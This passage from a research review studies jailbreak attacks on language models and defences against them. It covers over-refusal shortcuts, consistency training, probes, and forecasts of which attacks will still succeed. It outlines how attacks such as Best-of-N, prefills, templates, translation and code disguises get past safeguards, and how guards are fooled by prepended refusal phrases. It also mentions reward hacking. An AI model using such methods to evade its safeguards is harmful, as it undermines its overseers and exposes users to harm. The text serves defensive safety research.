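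Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test on four open models that had received ordinary safety training. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and presented each in three forms. One was plain text. Another placed the plain text inside an attack template, which announces that the text is encoded and asks the model to work with it. The third used the same template and also replaced the letters with lookalike characters. These are the refusal rates:

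| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Template, harmful | Template, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 10% | 99% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 11% | 92% | 12% | 88% | 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% | 16% | 98% | 46% | 93% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 1% | 60% | 12% | 91% | 64% |

They summarise each pair of rates by the harm gap, R(1, a) − R(0, a). Llama's gap was 83 points with plain text, 16 with the template and −1 with encoded text. The template alone therefore made Llama refuse most harmless requests, although it did not hide their content. In Qwen the template had almost no effect, and the altered characters caused the whole drop in the gap. A test using only harmful prompts would have shown a slight improvement for Llama, from 93% to 98% refused.

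Llama reacts almost entirely to the format of encoded text. All four models could decode at least 88% of the text, so inability to read it doesn't explain this behaviour. The result depends on the encoding, however. With another character set, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Mistral refused everything in that set, but it couldn't read the text at all, so its refusals don't show whether it recognises harm.

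The harm gap can also show improvements that don't appear in the refusal rate for harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared Tülu 3 across successive stages of training (SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning). Refusals of encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. Refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap widened from 20 points to 46. Performance on plain-text requests improved by about the same amount, so performance on encoded requests remained about as far behind as before.

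Models can also make the opposite error, complying with a harmful request that lacks the usual signs. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed the overtly alarming language from requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, while keeping their intent. The average attack success rate (ASR) across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. The rewriting changed more than individual words, so missing cues may not account for the entire rise. Still, the result suggests that a low ASR on such a benchmark can depend heavily on how obviously harmful its requests sound.

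### Models trained against attacks

The clearest sign of a shortcut in a model adversarially trained against jailbreaks is in R2D2's behaviour. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed in 2024 that HarmBench phrases its harmful requests as commands. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. It also refused harmful commands but answered harmful requests phrased as polite questions. In these examples, its response depended on how the request was phrased and not on whether it was harmful, as expected if the model relied only on the shortcut.

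Xhonneux and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they chatted with their own models, which were trained against embedding attacks, although those models refused far fewer harmless commands. They built two small test sets, one of harmful requests phrased politely and one of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands. The matched examples are anecdotes, so they don't show how often the R2D2 model would follow the rule. The reliance on grammar is also an unusual artifact because it came from the benchmark's style and not from the attacks, so a control model trained on the same commands without attacks might have learned the same rule.

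Training against an active attacker does not always produce such a shortcut. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-priority instructions when a user or a document tries to override them. During training, a second model kept revising its attacks against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. Guo and colleagues expected the model to learn shortcuts such as "if you see a password, refuse", so they varied the tasks and included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, counting refusals of these as failures.

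They tested the model on TensorTrust, a set of attacks outside the training data. Resistance rose from 76% to 91% when the user's message conflicted with the developer's instruction. In another version of the test, the higher-priority instruction allowed what the user asked, and the score barely changed, from 91% to 90%. If the model had learned to refuse whatever looks like an attack, this second score should have fallen. This is good behavioural evidence against a broad shortcut in this model, but the test covers conflicts between instructions, not harmful requests in general.

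### Looking for the shortcut inside a model

No published study seems to have run the four-way test on a model adversarially trained against jailbreaks while also examining its activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which is not about adversarial training, reports that classifiers can use early-layer activations to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones, and interprets this as early encoding of adversarial intent. But jailbreak prompts usually differ from benign ones in both harm and form, so the classifiers could be detecting either.

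Probes can also learn shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of three models to distinguish malicious from ordinary prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these prompts malicious. When the researchers also changed the sentence structure, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the prompts tested.

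The probes had therefore learned mainly how malicious prompts are phrased. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections, with accuracies from 84% to 100%. The models may still have represented harm, but the probes could separate the training collections by phrasing without using that information.

The counting example shows how large this contamination can be. Suppose harm adds a vector u to the average activation and the artifact adds a vector w. In the unbalanced training data, harmful prompts average m + u + 0.95w and harmless ones m + 0.05w, where m is the average for harmless prompts without the artifact. The difference of means is then

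u + 0.9w

If the artifact is equally common in both groups, the w terms cancel and the difference is u. A direction computed from unbalanced prompts, however, also contains nearly the full effect of the artifact. Ablating that direction could stop refusals by removing either the harm component or the artifact component, so stopping them would not show that the model had been responding to harm.

To recognize harm regardless of the attack, a model would need a signal that tracks harm even when the attack's artifacts change. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* identifies a possible source of this signal in attention heads that stay active under attack. A detector built from such features without further training had an average F1 score (which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms) of 0.888 for Llama-3-8B across ten test sets, slightly above the safety classifier WildGuard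 at 0.880, but only 0.752 for Llama-2-7B. High scores on attack prompts support invariance only if the harmless test prompts contain the same artifacts. Even then, the signal may not affect whether the model refuses.

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the harm gap with probes but withdrew the result. They had fitted a probe to the same prompts they scored with it, so it could identify individual prompts instead of the property they wanted to measure. They also found that prompt length alone separated their harmful and harmless sets. It remains unclear whether Llama loses the information about harm when a prompt uses the attack template or keeps it and refuses anyway.

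Researchers have come closest to locating a shortcut in safety guards such as Llama Guard. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the training data for one such guard, WildGuard, were labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data could learn to classify replies with refusal language as safe, even when harmful content follows. When the researchers added refusal phrases to the start of harmful replies, at least one of three phrases changed WildGuard's verdict to "unharmful" for 37.7% of the replies, compared with 0.7% for three unrelated control sentences.

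Feng and colleagues then searched seven guards for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons to suppress. Suppressing them reduced the average rate of such errors from 16.4% to 3.4% and had little effect on the guards' ability to recognise genuine refusals. The search used phrases at the start of replies, but the suppression also worked when the phrases came later and on a different dataset. The shortcut therefore seems to depend partly on components that the guards largely don't need for recognising genuine refusals. Because the search selected components for their effect on the errors, it may have found an effective place to block the shortcut rather than the place where the guards compute it.

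Researchers could run a similar search on a robustness-trained chat model, suppressing components to find which ones make it refuse harmless prompts that contain an artifact. If suppressing those components also made the model comply with attacks that contain the artifact, but it still refused plain harmful requests, its resistance to those attacks would have depended on the shortcut.

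## Training a model to recognise the same request in any wording

A model can satisfy robustness training by refusing anything that looks like an attack. Consistency training is meant to prevent this by pairing each disguised prompt with the plain request inside it and training the model to treat both alike.

### Copying replies or copying activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the original model answers the plain prompt and is then fine-tuned to give the same answer, word for word, to the disguised prompt. Other researchers had devised BCT to reduce biases such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong.

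Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the residual stream and ignores the reply. Its loss is

L_ACT = mean over t and l of ‖h_trained(disguised) − h_original(plain)‖²

where h is the activation at token position t and layer l. The mean covers every layer, but only the run of tokens that ends both prompts, because training on all positions was unstable. ACT therefore suits attacks that put text before a request and leave the request intact. If an attacker rewrites the request as a poem, the two prompts may share only the last few template tokens.

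Before training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to check that matching activations could help. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time with all layers patched, 65% with one layer patched and 49% with none.

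The jailbreak training data consisted of disguised requests that a model answered even though it refused the plain versions. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) cut the attack success rate on the ClearHarm test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, the attack success rate was 5.7% after BCT and 38.1% after activation consistency training (ACT). But the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model.

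A later study of five smaller open models, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), did not reproduce BCT's benefit. Average ASR on ClearHarm was 35% before BCT and 36% after it. The study had only 65 to 175 usable training requests per model, compared with 830 to 1,330 examples for Irpan and colleagues. BCT would also probably have had little effect if the test requests were undisguised, because it trains a model to copy its own behaviour on plain requests.

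Even where BCT works, the model may have learned to refuse attack prompts without recognising the plain request inside them. Irpan and colleagues kept only training pairs in which the model refused the plain request, so every target reply was a refusal. On these pairs, BCT amounts to ordinary refusal training on attack prompts, with refusals in the model's own words.

In the earlier worked example, Model A places harmful prompts at 4 and harmless ones at 0, and refuses anything above 2. If a disguise lowers any prompt by 3, the model could learn to add 3 whenever it detects the disguise, which returns harmful prompts to 4 and harmless ones to 0. It could instead learn to set the value to 4, but it would then refuse disguised harmless prompts as well. Both rules fit harmful pairs equally well. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises to the training data would rule out the second rule.

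ACT makes such a shortcut harder, because real activations contain thousands of numbers that differ between requests, and no single replacement matches them all. This may be why the ACT model answered more harmless prompts. But ACT also stopped far fewer attacks, so the reason may instead be that it changed the model less.

### What the two methods change inside the model

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to resist suggested answers, using either bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) or activation consistency training (ACT), and tracked both losses in each case. Both methods made the model less sycophantic, but ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss, and BCT increased the distance between the model's activations on prompts with and without the suggestion. A model can evidently learn to answer two prompts alike without its activations moving towards the ACT target.

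The increase in distance is harder to interpret. The ACT loss measures distance from the original model's activations. If Irpan and colleagues used the same measure here, BCT may have shifted the activations for all prompts, including plain ones, without moving plain and disguised prompts further apart. Comparing the activations for plain and disguised prompts within the trained model would settle this.

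Gautam and colleagues added two more internal targets, the activations inside MLP blocks and the distribution of each head's attention. They then measured the average shift that each method produced in Gemma-3-4B at the last prompt token, using 300 questions with a suggested wrong answer:

Δ = mean(h_trained − h_original)

At layer 13, the shifts from ACT and the two new methods had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's shift was nearly orthogonal to theirs. In the MLP output at layer 28, BCT's shift pointed partly the opposite way, with similarities of −0.22 to −0.45. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce the direction shared by the other three methods, so the consistency losses probably did.

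The unusual direction is weak evidence about how output matching works, because BCT barely worked on this model. The direction could be specific to cases where BCT fails. Before training, the user's suggestion raised the share of answers that matched it by 52.0 percentage points. The rise was 52.4 points after BCT and 0.1 after ACT.

Gautam and colleagues also copied one activation from the ACT model, at layer 26, into the original model. This corrected 78% of the answers that the original model got wrong and the ACT model got right. But the stream at the last prompt token already holds most of what determines the next token this late in the network, and in this test the next token is the answer. I would therefore expect the copy to correct a large share of these answers however ACT had changed the earlier layers.

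These internal comparisons all concern sycophancy. For jailbreaks, Gautam and colleagues examined only models without consistency training. Jailbreak text drew attention away from the harmful request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so the overall shift in attention does not predict compliance. Switching off selected attention heads still reduced compliance and left behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

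### Correcting the model's own attempts

BCT trains on replies that the original model wrote in advance. The method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* uses replies that the model writes during training. The model replies to the disguised prompt, while a frozen copy of the original reads the plain request and scores every token of that reply. For token y_t, the training signal is

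δ_t = log p_trained(y_t | disguised prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_original(y_t | plain prompt, earlier tokens)

and training lowers its average. Suppose the model opens a harmful answer with a token to which it gives a probability of 0.5. If the frozen copy, which sees only the plain request, gives that token a probability of 0.001, δ_t is about 6.2, and training makes the token less likely.

The experimenters trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests disguised with PAIR and tested them on 100 other requests disguised the same way. Without training, the attack success rate was 32–38%. The on-policy method reduced it to 0–1%, and BCT reduced it to 0–4%.

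In a harder test, the experimenters used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against each defended model in turn. After BCT, the attacker succeeded on 12% of the held-out requests for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The two methods did about equally well on gpt-oss-20b. The paper gives two different averages for BCT under this attack. The abstract's 87% defence rate implies an attack success rate of 13%, but the results section reports 5%, which fits the figures for individual models.

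The low attack success rates under a trained attacker are good behavioural evidence of generalisation, because that attacker could search for disguises missing from the training pairs. The advantage over BCT is less certain. The BCT runs used a learning rate ten times as high, and BCT reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on three general benchmarks. BCT with a lower learning rate might have done less damage and generalised better. The study did not examine activations, so it can't show whether the trained models represent a disguised request the same way as the plain one.

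### Training against particular shortcuts

Developers can also look for the surface features a model relies on and train against them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeShortcut-Align* for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They targeted sensitive words and also the chat template, because safety-trained models refused fewer harmful requests without it.

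To score a word x_i, they replaced it with a neutral mask and measured how much the probability of a known refusal y changed:

S(x_i) = | mean over t of [log p(y_t | prompt with x_i masked) − log p(y_t | full prompt)] |

Liu and colleagues averaged this score over three versions of the prompt with different amounts of template. A high score shows that refusal depends on the word, but this dependence may be correct, because the word may be what makes the request harmful. They therefore kept the high-scoring words and had GPT-4o write harmless requests around them. They then trained the model on these harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, alongside the harmful requests.

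For the template, they ran each training prompt a second time with the model's attention to the template tokens blocked, and trained it to give the same safe reply:

L = L(y | full prompt) + α L(y | template blocked)

The table compares ordinary safety training with and without DeShortcut-Align. RL stands for reinforcement learning. The fourth column gives the average rise in ASR when the experimenters removed the template.

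| Model | Training | ASR with template | Rise without template (points) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | SFT | 9.8% | 12.8 | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | SFT + DeShortcut-Align | 13.9% | 3.6 | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | RL | 0.1% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | RL + DeShortcut-Align | 2.9% | 3.6 | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | RL | 0.5% | 11.7 | 42.3% |
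| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | RL + DeShortcut-Align | 5.0% | 3.7 | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL | 0.5% | 13.5 | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL + DeShortcut-Align | 1.7% | 5.4 | 18.7% |

Over-refusal fell sharply, but the ASR with the template in place rose slightly. The average ASR across three further attacks on the 7B model (PAIR, GCG and TAP) fell from 17.3% to 8.3% with SFT and from 7.3% to 2.3% with RL. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model now judges harmful intent, but their evidence is behavioural and does not establish this. PAIR and TAP both reword requests over several rounds, so their prompts may also share artifacts.

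The two parts of the method addressed different problems. In the 7B model with RL, the harmless requests alone cut over-refusal to 28.7% but doubled the effect of removing the template, from 6.5 to 12.9 points, so training against one shortcut can evidently make a model rely more on another. Blocking attention to the template alone cut the effect of removing it to 2.6 points but left over-refusal at 70.0%.

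Including harmless examples mattered more than identifying the right words to build them around. With SFT, harmless requests built around randomly chosen words cut over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, about two-thirds of the reduction achieved with high-scoring words. However, the random words raised the ASR more, to 19.8% compared with 14.1% for the high-scoring words.

Zhao and colleagues found signs that part of the decision to refuse forms at the template tokens after the request, so dependence on the template may not be a shortcut in the usual sense. Removing those tokens might remove a place where the model processes harm. Blocking attention to them in training could force the model to make that decision elsewhere. Patching before and after training could test this.

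### Separating the request from its framing

A model can treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one only if its activations still contain the request. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, looked for this information in models without robustness training. They built 6,269 prompts that combine different goals (what the user wants) with different framings (how the prompt presents it), so that many pairs share only a goal or only a framing.

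They then trained a small network to turn a frozen model's activation into two vectors, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing. The loss drew goal vectors together when prompts shared a goal, and framing vectors together when prompts shared a framing. It also penalised overlap between the two vectors and errors in reconstructing the original activation from them.

The goal and framing vectors were only partly separated. In four models, a prompt's goal explained 30% to 37% of the variance in the goal vector and 18% to 20% in the framing vector. Its framing explained 22% to 29% of the variance in the framing vector and 12% to 18% in the goal vector. Llama-3-8B separated framing least, with framing explaining 22% of the variance in the framing vector and 18% in the goal vector. Goal and framing information also peaked at different layers.

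This is evidence that a request leaves a recognisable trace inside the model under different framings, which consistency training could amplify. The evidence is limited in the same way as a probe result, because the added network did the separating and the model itself may not use the result. The goal vector may also encode a request's topic without encoding whether the request is harmful.

Farzam and colleagues' jailbreak detector uses only the framing vector and flags prompts whose framing is unlike that of about 1,200 harmless prompts. The version that selected the best layer was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector. But because it doesn't use the goal, it could flag a harmless request in an attack-like framing, as a shortcut would.

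### When the plain answer is wrong

Consistency training treats the model's answer to the plain request as correct. If a model refuses 90 of 100 plain harmful requests, training it to be perfectly consistent makes it refuse those 90 in any wording and fulfil the other 10 in any wording. If it mistakenly refuses a plain harmless request, it also learns to refuse other wordings of that request. Irpan and colleagues filtered out training pairs in which the model's answer to the plain request was unsafe, which avoids reinforcing those answers but doesn't correct them.

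In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this risk on 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. ACT increased sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and BCT by 10.0, although BCT reduced it in 7 of 20 runs. However, ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task, by 55.2 points, and BCT reduced it by 48.5.

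These results don't contradict those of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani point out that their models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so training copied that sycophancy. Across the consistency methods they tested, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. The risk of making a model more sycophantic therefore depends heavily on how it behaves before training.

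The average score for harmful compliance on StrongREJECT also rose, from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. Most of these runs used consistency methods other than ACT and BCT. Ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of the rise, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that training on harmless tasks alone made models fulfil more harmful requests.

Training a model to be consistent in one respect can also make it less safe in another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%, which they attribute to the model learning to keep engaging under pressure when it should have refused. The test measured behaviour, so the internal cause is unknown.

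### Disguises outside the training pairs

A model can treat every training pair consistently and still fail on a new kind of rewrite. HARC had this problem with code-based attacks, and consistency training is not guaranteed to prevent it. Irpan and colleagues tested unfamiliar jailbreaks, but their averages combine these with familiar ones.

In the sycophancy experiments in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore one kind of misleading cue and tested them on five others. BCT made Llama-3.1-8B follow the new cues less often. It brought no average improvement in GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because that model became more likely to follow a cue spread over several turns of conversation.

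An alternative method rewards the model for choosing the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue, and doesn't constrain the rest of the reply. It reduced the average effect of the new cues in both models. The looser target may have helped, but the method also used reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the target's effect.

BCT also made both models less likely to mention a cue when it still changed their answer. A control trained on pairs of identical plain prompts showed that the consistency loss caused this. Training a model to copy the plain reply word for word penalises any mention of the cue, and the model can stop mentioning the cue while it still influences the answer.

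## Whether internal measurements predict which attacks still work

Consistency training can fail when a request is disguised in a way that the training pairs didn't cover, and developers usually discover such failures by trying new attacks. An internal measurement would be more useful if it could identify the weakness beforehand. Many papers on refusal directions and circuits suggest that their findings can do this, but their claims range from explaining one past failure to predicting the next.

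### Explaining, correlating and forecasting

Explanations are easiest to produce after the fact, when researchers know that an attack worked and can examine the model for something that fits. The explanations of LAT's weakness to its own refusal direction, ReFAT's failures in other languages and the link between circuit type and attack type all began this way. Researchers need to test such an explanation by changing the supposed cause, which should change the result of the attack. Even an explanation that passes this test may not apply to a different attack.

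Correlating an internal measure with ASR across models could show more, but it requires more data. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation has to exceed about 0.88 with five models and about 0.67 with nine. The ASRs should come from adaptive attacks, since replayed prompts greatly understated how vulnerable late R2D2 checkpoints were. Studies also need to measure over-refusal, because a few models that refuse everything could produce the correlation by themselves.

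Researchers making a forecast must commit to a prediction before anyone runs the attack. The attack should belong to a family they did not use to build the measure. Suppose that attack A succeeds 80% of the time and attack B 20%, and a probe has learned only to tell A from B. If it predicts success for every A prompt and failure for every B prompt, it will be right 80% of the time on new prompts from either attack, but it will have no basis for predicting whether attack C will succeed.

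The forecast also has to improve on what testers could predict from behaviour. If E is the average error in the predicted ASR, the improvement is

gain = 1 − E(behaviour and internals) / E(behaviour alone)

If predictions from behaviour alone are off by an average of 10 percentage points and adding the internal measurement cuts this to 8, the error falls by 20%. No published study seems to have reported such a reduction for robustness-trained models on an unseen family of attacks.

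### What behaviour alone can predict

Forecasts based on models' behaviour are already quite good. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) mapped 79 models by how similarly they answered the same prompts. They then predicted a new model's attack success rate from its neighbours' rates and its own results on a small sample of attack prompts.

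With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, this method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. At that sample size, 84% of the weight in the prediction came from the new model's own results, so most of the information came from trying some attacks. The map helped most with five prompts or fewer. Maps built from harmless prompts predicted ASR about as well as maps built from a typical category of harmful prompts. But the method forecasts results for new models within one collection of attack prompts, and Helm and colleagues did not hold out an entire attack method.

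The number of attempts can be forecast too. In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker submits many randomly altered copies of a request and needs only one to succeed. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models each request b as having a barrier E_b, so that one attempt succeeds with probability of about exp(−E_b). After N attempts,

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − average over b of exp(−N exp(−E_b))

Suppose one request succeeds on 1% of attempts and another on 0.01%. Their average ASR is about 32% after 100 attempts and about 82% after 10,000. Most of the increase comes from the harder request, so a forecast must account for how widely the barriers vary as well as their average.

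The full model has five parameters. It was fitted to results from up to 100 alterations per request and predicted ASRs at 10,000 alterations, including on requests left out of the fitting. Biroli describes the barriers as features of the residual stream, but estimates them from the models' outputs. The forecast applies to the same attack with more alterations and does not cover iterative attacks such as GCG and PAIR.

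### Probes that meet a new attack

Predictions from internal measurements have been much less accurate when the attack changes. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the last prompt token whether each attempt would succeed. On new prompts from attack methods seen in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for two others.

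Kirch and colleagues then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and probes often did worse than random guessing. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model that had received little safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. The probes may also have learned which methods usually work, as in the example of A and B.

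The features did affect the models' behaviour. Shifting activations in the direction that a nonlinear probe associated with success nearly doubled the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests. A measurement can therefore identify something that affects compliance and still fail to predict whether a new attack will succeed, because that attack may work through a different mechanism.

Prefill attacks are an extreme case. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a probe separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly in four small models (AUC 0.99 to 1.00). But its AUC for predicting which harmful prompts the attack would succeed on was 0.49 to 0.52, close to chance (0.5). The attacker's text comes after the tokens the probe measures, so it can't affect the measurement. Prompts that the models went on to answer still had average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98.

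### Measurements across models and attacks

Two larger comparisons are often relevant to claims about prediction, although neither tests a forecast. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. They used a probe to estimate how safe each jailbreak prompt looked to the model, which they call representation deception. They also measured the activity of a few components that promote agreement (A₊) or refusal (A₋). For a prompt x, the shift in this circuit is

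ΔA = [A₊(x) − A₊(safe prompts)] + [A₋(harmful prompts) − A₋(x)]

The shift is large when a jailbreak activates the agreement components and suppresses the refusal components. Across prompts, its correlation with representation deception was 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the model. Both quantities are internal, so the correlation does not show that either predicts attack success rate.

Some of the agreement between the two measures also comes from the method itself. He and colleagues found the words that the probe's direction most promoted ("Sure" and "Sorry" in Llama-2 7B), then selected the components that contributed most to those words. A prompt that moves the activations along the probe's direction will therefore tend to change both measures.

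Internal measurements varied widely between attacks. On a scale where plain harmful requests score 1, the main refusal head in Llama-2 7B scored about 0.10 under DeepInception but 0.9997 under both GCG and PAIR. A detector that flags low scores on this head would therefore have missed GCG and PAIR. Some successful attacks also had probe readings close to those of plain harmful prompts. In many of these, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so a measurement taken before the first word would have predicted only the initial refusal.

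Xu and colleagues compared hidden states for 13 attacks in their survey. For each attack and layer, they measured what they call the depth of disruption,

μ = distance(mean h for successful prompts, mean h for failed prompts)

For most attacks, the difference was largest in the final layers, as expected just before the model begins an answer or a refusal. Calculating μ also requires knowing which prompts succeeded, so it can describe a failure only after it has happened. In an early layer, successful prompts clustered by attack method, so a probe could again recognise the method without predicting anything about a new one.

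Their tests of defences are more informative about prediction. Hidden State Guard uses a classifier on the model's activations to block prompts. The table shows the share of successful attempts that Hidden State Guard and circuit breakers each prevented, for five of the 13 attacks.

| Attack | Hidden State Guard, Llama-3-8B | Hidden State Guard, Mistral-7B | Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers, Mistral-7B |
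|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several turns of conversation (ActorBreaker) | 45.5% | 31.8% | 24.3% | 62.9% |
| Translation (MultiJail) | 48.9% | 20.3% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Request hidden in code | 100% | 100% | 28.7% | 80.1% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 23.0% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 67.6% |

The guard stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks, but at most about half for the other two, translated requests and long conversations. Someone who had validated it only on the 11 would have expected much better results on those two.

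Circuit breakers left different weaknesses in the two models. Code-based attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on the protected Llama model but 14.5% on the protected Mistral model, while circuit breakers blocked nearly all of DrAttack's previous successes on Llama but only a quarter on Mistral. Knowing the training method is evidently not enough to predict a model's remaining weaknesses, and a useful forecast would need measurements from that particular model.

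### Attacking the internals to predict attacks on the input

The method closest to a real forecast of which attacks still work measures how well a model withstands changes to its weights or activations. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had undergone training to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They subjected each version to five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, such as disturbing activations, removing weights or fine-tuning.

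Models that were vulnerable to disturbed activations or fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks that were not used in their training. Three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in success across the 11 attacks, so weaknesses to different attacks overlapped considerably. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on the study, also suggests pruning, the removal of weights, as a possible proxy for an unknown prompt attack.

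Of the 65 models, 64 are checkpoints from eight training runs, with eight from each run, so they are not fully independent. A correlation across them could partly reflect how far each run had progressed. If weaknesses overlap so much, the success of one prompt attack might also predict the success of another as well as tampering does, so predictions from tampering should be compared with predictions from other prompt attacks.

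Fine-tuning is more useful for setting an upper limit on the danger than for predicting its size. In the model trained with circuit breakers' rerouting loss, accuracy on the hazardous questions was 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original 70%. Using the tampering result to predict accuracy under prompt attacks would have given a figure 38 points too high, though this error is on the cautious side.

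These figures concern multiple-choice answers, not refusals. Che and colleagues also used jailbreaks to attack nine fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, including models trained with LAT and circuit breakers. The nine models have different developers and training data, and there are too few of them to separate the effect of an internal property from the effects of their other differences.

### Refusing while harmful replies remain likely

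A forecast also depends on what counts as failure. Testers often use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and record one reply per prompt. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured how much probability lies on the replies that this procedure never produces. For a prompt x and replies y of length L, harmful reachability is

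H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over the replies y that a judge labels harmful

There are far too many possible replies to check, so the search followed only the most likely branches. In the main search experiments, it kept two tokens at each of eight steps, which gives at most 256 openings. A judge who sees only eight tokens can tell little more than whether the model has started to comply, so the measure concerns the beginning of harmful replies more than their content.

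Four models refused all 100 plain harmful requests under greedy decoding, but their reachability differed about a hundredfold. Kapoor and colleagues then put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and recorded the highest reachability for each request. The attack success rate (ASR) counts a request as broken if any template produced a harmful reply.

| Model | Greedy ASR, plain requests | Reachability, plain requests | ASR, 18 templates | Highest reachability, 18 templates |
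|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

If a request has a reachability of 0.211, ten random samples will include a harmful opening about 91% of the time. At a reachability of 0.004, they will include one about 4% of the time. A probe trained to predict greedy refusals would treat the two requests as the same, because the model refuses both under greedy decoding. Labelling each prompt with the share of harmful replies among many samples would distinguish them.

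Reachability on plain requests poorly predicted what happened under attack. The Qwen models looked about 50 times safer than Mistral on plain requests, but slightly less safe once the attack templates were added. A large margin on plain requests may therefore disappear when the prompt changes, and the same caution applies to a wide gap along a refusal direction.

Reachability did predict results when it was measured with the template in place. Its rank correlation with the ASR over 100 samples was 0.53 to 0.73, and choosing the template with the highest reachability gave 2.6 to 7.4 times the ASR of choosing at random. This measurement requires the tester to already have the attack, so it saves samples but doesn't predict new weaknesses. Reachability also failed to reliably select successful prompts within an automated search. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompts it selected succeeded 24.1% of the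 time, while a judge choosing from the same search found a success 58.3% of the time.

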